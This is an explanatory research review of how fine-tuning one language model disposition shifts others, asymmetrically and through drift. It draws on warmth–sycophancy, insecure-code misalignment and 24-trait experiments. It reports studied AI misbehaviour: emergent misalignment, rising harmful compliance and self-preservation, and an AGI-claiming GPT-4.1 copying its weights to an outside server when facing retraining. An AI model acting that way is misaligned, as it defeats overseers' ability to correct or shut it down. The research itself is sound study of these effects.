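# One-way influence between language model dispositions, and what it means for training order

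## What does it mean for one disposition to depend on another more than the reverse?

A language model's disposition is a tendency that shows across many prompts, such as agreeing with users whatever they believe (sycophancy), refusing harmful requests, seeking power or sounding warm. Developers shape dispositions by training a model further after it has learned to predict text, and training aimed at one disposition often changes others. The effect can be stronger in one direction. For example, training for warmth might raise sycophancy a good deal while training for sycophancy barely changes warmth, in which case sycophancy depends on warmth more than the reverse. If such dependencies are common, a developer who wants a model to have several dispositions may have reason to care which one to train first.

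### Dispositions and their measurement

Researchers also call dispositions traits or propensities. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, from its capabilities, meaning what it can do. A model that can write a good phishing email but reliably declines to has the capability without the disposition.

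To measure a disposition, researchers write questions that could reveal it and sample several answers to each, because a model's answers are partly random and one answer proves little. A second model, the judge, scores the answers against a written description of the trait, which gives an average score or a rate. In *Behavioral Couplings*, for example, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask a model ten questions per behaviour, each under ten random seeds, and report the share of the 100 answers in which the judge found the behaviour.

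These scores are convenient and somewhat fragile. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that a single average depends on the mix of situations in the question set, that the questions are often hypothetical, and that the score can confuse what a model is inclined to do with what it is able to do. They would rather estimate a model's position θ on a trait scale. Each test item gets a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the model should succeed when θ falls between them:

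P(success) = K · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1; a sets how sharp the two edges are, and K scales the peak to 1. For example, a reckless model and a timid one both do badly on a question about a gamble. Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities on a common scale from −3 to +3. The limits are still rough. A rating model that was not shown the intended limits reproduced both exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. The studies of warmth and insecure code described below use plain averages and rates, so their numbers depend on the choice of questions.

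### Ways of changing a disposition

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make a set of example answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a standard pipeline of pre-training on raw text, then SFT, then a preference stage that uses DPO or RL from human feedback. Some developers add GRPO on tasks with checkable answers.

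LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can run any of these methods with fewer computing resources. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a correction UV, where U has r columns, V has r rows, and r can be as small as 8.

To steer a model, an experimenter adds a vector associated with a trait to the model's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), adding a vector for "evil" to a fixed 7-billion-parameter Olmo model raised the judge's score for that trait by up to about 20 points, depending on which pre-training checkpoint supplied the vector.

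### The spillover matrix

Suppose a laboratory makes three copies of one model. It trains one copy towards warmth, one towards sycophancy and one towards refusing harmful requests. It then scores every copy on all three traits and subtracts the original model's scores. The numbers here are invented:

| Trained towards | Change in warmth | Change in sycophancy | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
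| Warmth | +30 | +12 | −2 |
| Sycophancy | +3 | +25 | −8 |
| Refusal | −2 | −1 | +20 |

Rows are trained traits and columns are measured traits. The diagonal entries are on-target effects, the changes that training produces in the traits it targets. The off-diagonal entries are spillover, where S(A→B) is the change in trait B after training towards trait A.

An asymmetry is a difference between two mirrored cells. In this example, S(warmth→sycophancy) is +12 and S(sycophancy→warmth) is +3, so sycophancy depends on warmth more than the reverse. Warmth and refusal show no asymmetry because both cells are −2. Here, "depends" means only that pushing one trait moves the other, whatever the mechanism.

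Raw gaps can mislead because a run that changes its own trait more will also tend to change other traits more. In this invented example, the warmth run moved warmth by 30 points and the sycophancy run moved sycophancy by only 25. Dividing each run's off-target effect by its on-target effect gives 0.40 for the warmth run and 0.12 for the sycophancy run, so the gap remains, though a smaller one might not. The two off-target scores also measure different traits with different sets of questions, so a point of warmth may not be equivalent to a point of sycophancy.

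Correlations cannot replace the matrix, because a correlation between two traits is the same in both directions and so cannot show which trait depends more on the other. For example, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that when models played assigned characters, the more agreeable characters were also more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. Even if we treat the assigned character as an intervention on agreeableness, the experiment measures only how agreeableness affects sycophancy, so the matrix entry for the reverse effect is still missing.

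### Spillover, forgetting and order

Asymmetric spillover is easy to confuse with unequal forgetting and with order effects. Forgetting is the loss, during a later training stage, of what an earlier stage taught. An order effect is a difference between a model that trained on A and then B and one that trained on the same data in the opposite order. Write M(A) for the model after training on A alone, and M(AB) for the model after A and then B:

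| Quantity | Training runs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric spillover | A alone; B alone | Change in B from the start to M(A), against change in A from the start to M(B) |
| Unequal forgetting | A then B; B then A | Loss of A from M(A) to M(AB), against loss of B from M(B) to M(BA) |
| Order effect | A then B; B then A | M(AB) against M(BA), on any trait |

All the models in the table come from two ordered runs, each with a copy saved at the halfway point. The three quantities can still differ completely.

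If training effects simply add up, the order of training makes no difference, even when spillover is asymmetric. In the invented matrix, warmth training raises warmth by 30 points and sycophancy by 12, while sycophancy training raises sycophancy by 25 points and warmth by 3. Doing both, in either order, leaves warmth 33 points above the start and sycophancy 37 points above it.

If we instead remove the spillover and let each new stage erase half of the previous stage's gains, training warmth first leaves the final model with gains of 15 points in warmth and 25 in sycophancy. Training sycophancy first leaves it with gains of 30 points in warmth and 12.5 in sycophancy. The order effect is large even though neither trait spills into the other and each loses the same share of its gain when trained first.

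Forgetting is also harder to isolate than it appears from the table. In the matrix, sycophancy training lowers refusal by 8 points in a model with no special refusal training. If a laboratory trains refusal first and sycophancy second, and refusal then falls by 8 points, ordinary spillover accounts for the whole fall. Only a larger fall would suggest that the sycophancy training had undone the refusal training. The run on sycophancy alone therefore also serves as a control for forgetting.

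A one-sided dependency is a reason to prefer one training order only if the effect of the second stage depends on what the first stage did. Gradient arguments can make this condition precise.

### Two well-known results, each in one direction

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's responses in 1,617 real conversations with people, making the tone warmer without changing the content. They used SFT on the rewrites to train five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. Before and after the training, they asked each model factual and medical questions with checkable answers. Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average.

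To test sycophancy, they appended a false belief to each question, such as the user's guess that London is the capital of France. On these questions the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and they were about 40% more likely to affirm the false belief. Sycophancy in the strict sense accounts for only part of the 11 points, because warm models err more even when the user offers no opinion. The gap between warm and original models was 6.8 points on plain questions and 12.1 on questions with both a false belief and an emotional remark, so what the user added accounts for about 5 points of the larger gap.

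To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" style, direct and emotionally neutral. The retrained models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. This seems to be good evidence that warmth was responsible, but Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They enlarged the dataset to 15,870 conversations and added the control they thought was missing, SFT on the original responses with no rewriting for tone. Across three model families, this control did damage comparable to the warm version's, or worse.

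Their sycophancy figures are less decisive than their accuracy figures. In Qwen3-8B, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 6.4% to 4.1% after plain SFT and to 4.4% after warm SFT. In Llama-3.1-8B, it barely changed under either. Because the models start so close to zero, the test has little room to show an extra effect of warmth. Some of the original result is probably drift, the change that follows almost any fine-tuning whatever its target. But the two studies differ in dataset size and in how they test sycophancy, and they do not establish how much of the result is drift.

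The insecure-code result is better supported in this respect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. To measure the on-target effect, they tested the model on held-out tasks, where it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. To measure spillover, they asked it eight open questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, and the team filtered out incoherent replies. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

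Models trained in the same way on secure code did not show similar behaviour, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when a user had openly asked for it, for example for teaching. Generic drift cannot easily explain this pattern. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the comparison in four model families, including GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four.

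However, the 20% depends on the answer format and the length of training as well as on the pair of behaviours. Asking the same questions with a Python template for the answer raised the misalignment rate in every insecure-code model that Betley and colleagues tested. When they tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through fine-tuning, the secure-code and insecure-code versions diverged on the coding task before step 40 and on misalignment only afterwards. An experimenter who stopped at step 40 would have recorded an on-target effect with hardly any spillover.

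Neither study measured the reverse direction. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a model to be sycophantic and then score its warmth. Their cold fine-tuning doesn't fill this gap, because it lowers warmth and so still belongs to the warmth row of the matrix. Betley and colleagues also produced misaligned models by fine-tuning on number sequences written by a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned". However, they tested those models on variants of the same eight questions, not on coding tasks.

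*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI-written code, provides the closest evidence for the missing cell. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on online comments and then checked the Python code they wrote. Toxic comments raised the rate of vulnerabilities by 34% in relative terms, and harmless comments raised it by 16%, so nearly half of the rise came with any non-code text. This suggests that hostile language has some influence on insecure code. The results cannot show which direction is stronger, because a model trained on toxic comments differs from a broadly misaligned assistant, and a 34% relative rise in vulnerabilities is not on the same scale as a 20% rate of misaligned answers.

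Hahm and colleagues cite both the warmth and the insecure-code results as examples of behavioural coupling, their term for cases where fine-tuning on one behaviour brings out another. The term fits because it implies nothing about the reverse effect, whose size cannot be inferred from the measured one. Sycophantic training answers may well be full of friendly praise. If so, sycophancy training could raise warmth more than warmth training raises sycophancy, and the dependency would run opposite to the one the published result seems to suggest. Finding out requires both training runs, at comparable strength, from the same starting model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) attempted this for 24 traits at once in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*.

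## Does training one trait shift another more than the reverse?

For the 24 traits that Hunter and colleagues studied, the answer depends on the training method. With GRPO, the effect of training trait A on trait B predicted the effect of training B on A fairly well. With SFT, it predicted very little, and in some pairs nearly all the influence ran one way.

### The 24-trait experiment

The traits come from personality psychology and AI safety. They include cooperation, caring about the user, power-seeking, narcissism, spitefulness and a few habits of reasoning, such as certainty. Hunter and colleagues' label "harm-refusal" is misleading. A high score means that the model helps when a user asks it to harm, sabotage or retaliate against someone, so "harmful compliance" is a clearer name.

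They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model (before its training as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised each trait in up to four ways:

| Method | What raises the trait | Models |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A standing instruction to show the trait | Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron |
| Examples in context | Eight sample answers placed before the question | Qwen3.5-9B, its base version |
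| SFT | LoRA training on 50 sample answers | All three |
| GRPO | Up to 15 steps of RL, with the judge's trait score as the reward | All three |

The ten combinations of method and model gave 240 runs, each with one random seed. Hunter and colleagues discarded 24 runs that failed to raise their target trait by at least 0.2 on the scale explained below. Each discarded run leaves a gap in the spillover matrix, and some of these gaps make it harder to tell which of two traits influences the other more. SFT towards neuroticism failed in all three models, so its effect on other traits is unknown. SFT towards agreeableness failed in Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron, perhaps because these assistants were already about as agreeable as the scale allows.

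Badly chosen questions can produce false spillover. If the sample answers for power-seeking also happen to be spiteful, a model trained on them will score higher on spitefulness simply because it learned from spiteful answers. To reduce this, Hunter and colleagues wrote a high-trait and a low-trait answer to every question and scored all the answers on every other trait. They removed questions whose answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, had a model rewrite them, and generated new questions until each trait had 50 for training and at least 100 for testing. Questions whose answers differ too much on only one unintended trait still pass this filter.

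The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, first decides whether an answer gives any evidence about the trait and then scores it from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues convert each score s into log-odds:

L = ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s))

They average L over the test questions for trait B and divide by the standard deviation of L for that trait, computed across questions and across the original and altered versions of the model. S(A→B) is the change in this figure when they raise trait A. A spillover of +1 therefore means the average log-odds for B rose by one standard deviation.

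Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale. Before the division, a rise from 50 to 55 adds 0.20, while a rise from 95 to 100 adds 2.45. This keeps small shifts visible in a trait that starts near zero, but it also magnifies a judge's small inconsistencies near the ends. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 answers and agreed closely overall, with a rank correlation of 0.92, though the correlation was as low as 0.69 for individual traits.

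Spillover was usually modest. Across all successful runs, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the targeted trait.

### The symmetry forecast

If spillover were symmetric, developers could search for dangerous side effects by training a harmful trait and seeing what else changed. For example, they could train a model to seek power, note which harmless-looking traits also increased, and expect training for those traits to increase power-seeking. This would take one training run per harmful trait instead of one per harmless-looking trait.

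Hunter and colleagues tested this idea by forecasting every S(A→B) from the mirrored runs, as follows:

1. Look up S(B→A). If it is positive, forecast the same number for S(A→B).
2. If it is negative, look for a run that trained B downwards, and forecast the negative of that run's effect on A. Such runs exist only for SFT and only for seven traits. Where there is none, use S(B→A) as it stands.
3. Drop the case if A starts near an end of its scale and the mirrored effect is below 0.1 in size, because A may have had no room to move. "Near an end" means that more than half of A's original scores are at most 5 or at least 95.
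4. Compute the rank correlation between the forecasts and the measured spillovers, over all remaining pairs and models.

The question is what happens to B when A rises, so the second step seems meant to take the forecast, where possible, from a run in which A rose.

For example, SFT towards spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43 on average. The forecast was therefore that SFT towards power-seeking would raise spitefulness by the same amount, but the measured increase was 0.12.

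The forecast reached a correlation of 0.56 for GRPO and 0.18 for SFT, where perfect symmetry would give 1. The backwards search is therefore close to useless for choosing SFT data. A benign trait that did not change when the model was trained to seek power may still raise power-seeking when it is trained itself, so the developer has to train on the benign data and measure the result. With GRPO, the backwards search can at least produce a shortlist of traits to test first, made up of the benign traits that moved most under harmful training. But a correlation of 0.56 still leaves many pairs in the wrong order, so the developer cannot use the search to conclude that a trait is safe.

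Random variation between runs probably doesn't fully explain the low SFT figure of 0.18. SFT spillover in the other two models predicted SFT spillover in the third at 0.71, which would be hard to explain if single runs were mostly noise. However, all three models learned from the same 50 answers per trait, so any quirks in those answers repeat across models, and drift may too. The 0.18 is good evidence that mirrored SFT effects differ, but weaker evidence that one disposition drives another.

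Hunter and colleagues do not explain why GRPO might be more symmetric, but two features of their design may contribute. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the sample answers for SFT, so training on its spiteful answers also teaches their tone, length and way of arguing. They concede that their data never isolate one trait. Under GRPO, the model being trained writes its own answers, and the reward depends on the trait score. Second, GRPO stopped early once the average reward had stayed at 0.85 or above for two steps, which made runs more alike in how far they shifted the traits they targeted. SFT ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, whatever the effect. Runs that shift their own trait more also shift other traits more, so uneven SFT runs would make two traits' effects on each other look less equal than they are.

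### Pairs in which one direction dominates

Spitefulness shows the clearest one-sided pattern. SFT towards it raised harmful compliance by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. It also shifted reasoning style far more than training on reasoning style shifted spitefulness. SFT towards power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and SFT towards narcissism or resource acquisition did not raise it (−0.05 and −0.17). Hunter and colleagues describe spitefulness as "downstream" of these darker traits, but by their own measurements power-seeking depends on spitefulness more than the reverse.

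Narcissism and honesty–humility, a personality trait that combines sincerity with modesty, show a similar asymmetry. Training towards honesty–humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training towards narcissism lowered honesty–humility by only 0.08. A developer who ran only the narcissism training would conclude that the two traits are barely related. The −0.59 figure is presumably based on two models, because SFT towards honesty–humility failed in Qwen3.5-9B. It may have failed because the model already scored high on the trait, in which case narcissism training had plenty of room to lower the score but did not.

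Hunter and colleagues do not divide the effects in such pairs by the change in the trained trait, so an influence can look weak because training changed that trait only a little. Their chart of mirrored pairs also includes only cases in which training a harmful trait moved a second trait by at least 0.5 on average and in the same direction in all three models. Selecting pairs because one effect is large tends to make the other effect look smaller, even if the true effects are equal.

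For some of the largest effects, the data mostly lack a measurement of the reverse effect. For example, SFT towards certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2 on average, but SFT towards agreeableness worked only in the base model. The data therefore can't show whether making either assistant more agreeable would make it less certain.

### Benign training that raised harmful traits

The backwards search would matter less if benign training had no harmful side effects. Hunter and colleagues found several, all positive in each of the three models:

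| SFT towards | Harmful trait that rose | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Harmful compliance | +0.84 |
| Risk affinity | Harmful compliance | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Deontological (rule-based) ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

The +0.84 rise in harmful compliance after cooperation training is in standard deviations of log-odds, not a percentage of harmful requests granted. Some of that rise may not be specific to cooperation training, because harmful compliance in Qwen3.5-9B also rose by 0.56 on average across SFT runs with other targets. The same cooperation training lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each, which is odd because cooperative people tend to be more agreeable and caring.

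One possible explanation is that a model trained to go along with people also goes along with harmful requests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives this some support. In that study, generic warmth training led a model to comply with harmful requests in a friendly tone, while training with a low-agreeableness persona produced refusals that were still warm.

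But *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested a related idea and found no consistent link between sycophancy and refusal. Training substantially raised or lowered sycophancy, measured on 400 prompts. Refusal was then tested on 296 clearly harmful requests, with no added user pressure, and usable help counted as compliance even if it came with a warning. Refusal did not reliably rise when sycophancy fell. Eagerness to please is therefore doubtful as a general explanation, and it does not account for why training towards risk affinity also raised harmful compliance.

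*What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2026) studies an effect closely related to that of claiming sentience. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two open models on 600 questions and answers in which the model says it is artificial general intelligence (AGI). They trained a control version to answer as a non-AGI system when asked the same kind of questions. Another model then placed each version in scenarios with working tools and tried to draw out behaviour such as resisting shutdown or undermining oversight.

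The AGI-claiming GPT-4.1 averaged 5.35 on a composite score for concerning behaviour, against 3.90 for the control. In both runs of a scenario that revealed imminent retraining, it sent its own weights to an outside server, which neither the control nor the original model did. The differences for the open models were within the margin of error, at +0.25 for Qwen3-30B and −0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.1. With 20 transcripts per model and one training seed, the evidence for GPT-4.1 is only suggestive.

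Fonseca Rivera and Africa modelled their experiment on *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), in which Chua and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious. By their account, those models' stated preferences shifted towards sadness about shutdown, a desire for memory and opposition to monitoring, with weaker effects in open models. In both designs, as described, the researchers train the self-description and then measure what else changes. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not train a model to protect itself and then ask whether it thought it was AGI, so their result covers only one direction of influence.

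A reader of their post objected that such training might teach lying and arrogance along with the claim. Hunter and colleagues' runs could have the same problem, because sample answers that claim sentience could also express attachment to continued existence. If they do, the +1.10 partly reflects the content of those answers.

### What predicts spillover better than symmetry

Hunter and colleagues tried several other ways of forecasting SFT spillover. The mirrored runs did worst:

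| Source of the forecast | Rank correlation with SFT spillover |
|---|---|
| SFT towards the same trait in the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait in the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of other SFT runs in the same model (drift) | 0.58 |
| GRPO towards the same trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
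| The model's forecast of its own changes | about 0.24 |
| Mirrored SFT runs | 0.18 |

System prompts are the most practical tool because they require no training. A developer can instruct the model to be cooperative and score it on the harmful traits to roughly predict how SFT towards cooperation would affect them. Examples in context worked better on the base model, at 0.67, but reached only 0.16 on the assistant version of the same model. If a smaller model is available, running the training on it may give a better prediction, though Hunter and colleagues had only two model families to compare. The ranking changes for GRPO, where other models predicted spillover at 0.63, mirrored runs at 0.56 and system prompts at 0.52.

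Claude Opus 5.5 could read the trait definitions, the questions and the judge's instructions, but none of the results. Theories of how models generalize did not help it, since it did about as well with no theory as with its best one, which was that traits pass through subtle statistical traces in training data. A language model's expert intuition is therefore a poor substitute for measurement.

Human psychology seems to show which traits are related, but not which one influences the other. To make the human forecast, Hunter and colleagues mapped each model trait to its nearest human counterpart, and Claude then filled in a matrix from known correlations in people. Because correlations are symmetric, the forecast gave −0.60 both for the effect of honesty–humility on narcissism and for the reverse, while the measured effects were −0.59 and −0.08. The forecast had a correlation of 0.63 with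 the measured effects of spitefulness training on other traits, but −0.26 with the effects of other training on spitefulness.

The same is true of factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among many measurements. Hunter and colleagues treated each altered version of a model as if it were a person taking a personality test. Across 19 of the traits, they found three factors that account for about half of the variation:

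| Factor | Traits with the strongest links |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking, sycophancy |
| Care | Agreeableness and caring about the user, against punitiveness |
| Principle | Honesty–humility, cooperation, deontological ethics |

The short factor names are simplifications, since Hunter and colleagues name each factor after its strongest traits. The factors were nearly the same in all three models, with similarity scores of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for random data. The SFT runs that trained towards higher trait scores support only one or two factors on their own, so the structure depends on pooling the different methods.

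Sycophancy belongs to the same factor as grandiosity, while cooperation belongs with honesty. This is another reason to doubt that cooperation training raises harmful compliance by making models eager to please. The strongest effect of a benign trait on a harmful one, that of claiming sentience on self-preservation, does not follow the factors. Claiming sentience belongs moderately to the grandiosity factor, but self-preservation has no clear link to any of the three. A developer who screened only for traits in the same factor would have missed this effect.

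### Mirrored measurements in other studies

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, also trained related dispositions separately and measured all of them. They fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on questionnaires for Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy, with the answers that give the highest possible score. Each dataset had at most 64 items. They then scored the models from 1 to 5 on a different questionnaire that covers the three traits. Subtracting the averages for the original models gives a complete spillover matrix:

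| Trained towards | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

These results show strong spillover between dark traits but hardly any evidence that the influence is stronger in one direction. Machiavellian training raised psychopathy by 1.70 points, and psychopathic training raised Machiavellianism by 1.23. But psychopathy rose most and narcissism least whichever trait the training targeted. Psychopathy also started lowest, at 2.16 against 2.73 for Machiavellianism, so it had more room to rise. Machiavellian training closed 60% of the gap to the maximum psychopathy score, and psychopathic training closed 54% of the gap for Machiavellianism. That difference means little, because scores within each group of trained models had standard deviations of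 roughly one point.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, came close to measuring one-way influence between human values such as security and hedonism. They changed a model's expression of one value at a time, by prompting, SFT or DPO, and divided the resulting shift in each other value by the gain in the target. This ratio can differ between A→B and B→A. But their main measure of entanglement is the correlation between two values' shifts across test scenarios, which is the same in both directions. The ratio also becomes unstable when the target value barely changes. One of their prompts for GPT-4o-mini produced a gain of only 0.02, which multiplies any error in another value's measured shift by fifty. Hunter and colleagues limit a similar problem by discarding runs that fail to shift the trait they were meant to train.

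The evidence for one-way effects is clearer for simple preferences, which are not dispositions in the sense used here. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told a teacher model to love a colour and had it write sequences of numbers. They trained a student, a copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone and measured how much more likely it became to name each of 30 colours as its favourite. This gave them a matrix of trained colours against measured colours. They built similar matrices for animals and cities, and describe them as generally asymmetric.

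In the student of a teacher that favoured vermilion, the log-probability of "vermilion" rose by 0.16, while that of "red" rose by 10.89. Across all conditions, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite in 75% of cases. The students saw only material such as numbers, code or arithmetic, with explicit mentions of the trait filtered out, so overt content cannot explain the pattern. One-way spillover may therefore be possible even with data that look clean, though this result for colours may not extend to dispositions such as cooperation.

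Their colour experiment also suggests that training length matters. After 43 steps, the matrix showed essentially one pattern, the same for every teacher. By step 471, the effective number of independent patterns had risen from 1.09 to 4.74. The SFT runs of Hunter and colleagues on the Qwen models made one pass through 50 examples in batches of eight, or about seven updates. If dispositions develop as colour preferences do, longer training might produce a more specific matrix, with different asymmetries.

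Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how a single trait spreads between topics. They trained models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often the models gave it on that topic and on another. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training, and converted both rates with the probit function, which maps a percentage to a position on a bell curve. For each pair of topics, the converted rates fell close to a straight line. The slope shows how fast unsafe advice spreads to the other topic as the model learns it on the training topic, so researchers can compare the spread in each direction between two topics without first matching the strength of training.

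For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the slope was 0.82 from medical advice to extreme sports, but only 0.16 from extreme sports to medical advice. If unsafe answers rise from 50% to 84% on the training topic and start at 16% on the other topic, a slope of 0.82 raises the other topic's share to about 43%, and a slope of 0.16 raises it to about 20%. OLMo-3 is an extreme case, since the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66 from sports to medicine. Sycophancy spread almost completely from legal or medical questions to other topics, which leaves little room for a difference between the two directions.

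These lines describe how one trait spreads from one topic to another, and nobody has yet shown that pairs of traits behave as regularly. The same method could test this, using SFT runs of several strengths towards spitefulness and towards power-seeking, with a line fitted for each trait. The lines would show whether the gap between +0.43 and +0.12 remains when both kinds of run shift the trait they target by the same amount.

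## How can a real asymmetry be told apart from noise, drift and unequal scales?

A gap like the one between spitefulness and power-seeking can appear even when neither trait has more influence over the other. The main reason is drift, in which fine-tuning moves some traits more than others regardless of its target.

### How drift imitates direction

Suppose that the link between two traits is perfectly symmetric, with strength p in both directions, and that any fine-tuning also moves each trait by its own fixed amount d. Then:

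S(A→B) = d_B + p

S(B→A) = d_A + p

S(A→B) − S(B→A) = d_B − d_A

The link cancels out, and the gap that remains is purely a difference in drift.

Hunter and colleagues estimate a trait's drift by averaging its change over all the SFT runs that targeted other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, claiming sentience drifted by +0.72 and caring about the user by −0.99. Even if neither trait influenced the other (p = 0), training the model to care about users would therefore raise its claims of sentience by 0.72, and training it to claim sentience would lower its care by 0.99. These effects have opposite signs and differ by 1.71, which is larger than any of the benign-to-harmful effects listed earlier. The pair is only an illustration, since SFT towards caring about the user failed in this model.

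Averaging over other runs may overstate drift, because the average includes any real influence the other traits have on B. Hunter and colleagues therefore also trained three copies of each model on datasets built in the same way but designed to bring out "nothing in particular". In Qwen3.5-9B, these neutral datasets raised claims of sentience by only 0.15 and lowered care for the user by 0.34, a gap of 0.49. Both estimates give the false asymmetry the same direction, but their sizes differ by a factor of more than three.

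Drift is a large part of SFT spillover by either estimate. SFT spillover had a correlation of 0.58 with the drift estimate from the average of other runs and 0.34 with the estimate from neutral datasets, compared with 0.18 for the mirrored runs. For predicting how training on A will change B, it is more useful to know how B usually changes than what training on B did to A.

### Where drift comes from

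In Qwen3.5-9B, drift mostly moves the model back towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base version and the assistant. Part of this correlation could come from a general pull towards the middle of each scale, but it was still 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues controlled for each trait's starting level. They suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes some of the character that the assistant acquired in post-training.

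*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes "elasticity", a theory that Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 and that would explain this. According to the theory, pre-training shapes the model's behaviour more strongly than alignment training because it uses far more data, so further training lets the model slip back towards its pre-trained behaviour.

A return to the base model can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-8B-Base towards 24 traits and recorded how its internal activations changed on 50 neutral prompts. In all 276 pairs of traits, the two changes pointed partly in the same direction, and the shared component made up about half the size of each change. Training started from the base model, so the fine-tuned models could not have been returning to it.

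The model that writes the training answers can also shift the trained model's traits. Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on neutral answers from three different models. With answers from Qwen3-8B, Llama's traits shifted towards Qwen's, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, and for Nemotron it was 0.38, which is no better than chance. A neutral control is therefore useful only if its answers come from the same model as the answers used to train the trait.

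Some fine-tuning causes little drift. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, and most changes in its Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic answers were within the margin of error. Training with a penalty for departing from the original model caused virtually no drift. But an average near zero can hide changes in individual traits. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned five models on neutral data and found almost no average change in their preferences for animals. The probability of naming a particular animal still varied during training, especially for animals the model already favoured.

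### General tendencies and links between particular traits

Drift belongs to the measured trait and does not depend on the trained one. Psychologists face the same problem when everyone in a group rates everyone else, because a high rating may reflect a generous rater or a popular person. Their social relations model, as *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* sets it out, splits each rating into four parts. Applied to spillover, it becomes:

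S(A→B) = m + s_A + r_B + g(A→B)

Here m is the average spillover, s_A is how much training towards A shifts other traits in general, r_B is how much B shifts regardless of which trait is trained, and g(A→B) is the remainder specific to this pair. Drift is part of r_B, and a strong training run raises s_A. Only a difference between g(A→B) and g(B→A) shows a one-way link specific to A and B.

A simple way to check for such a link is to add the gaps along a chain. If the gaps come only from the general terms, the A–B gap plus the B–C gap must equal the A–C gap. In the "dark triad" experiment of Lulla and colleagues, training for Machiavellianism raised psychopathy by 0.47 points more than the reverse. The two gaps through narcissism add up to −0.13 + 0.41 = 0.28. The mismatch is 0.19, or about 0.06 per pair when spread evenly over the three pairs, so the general terms can account for nearly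 all of the 0.47. However, the check has little power with only three traits.

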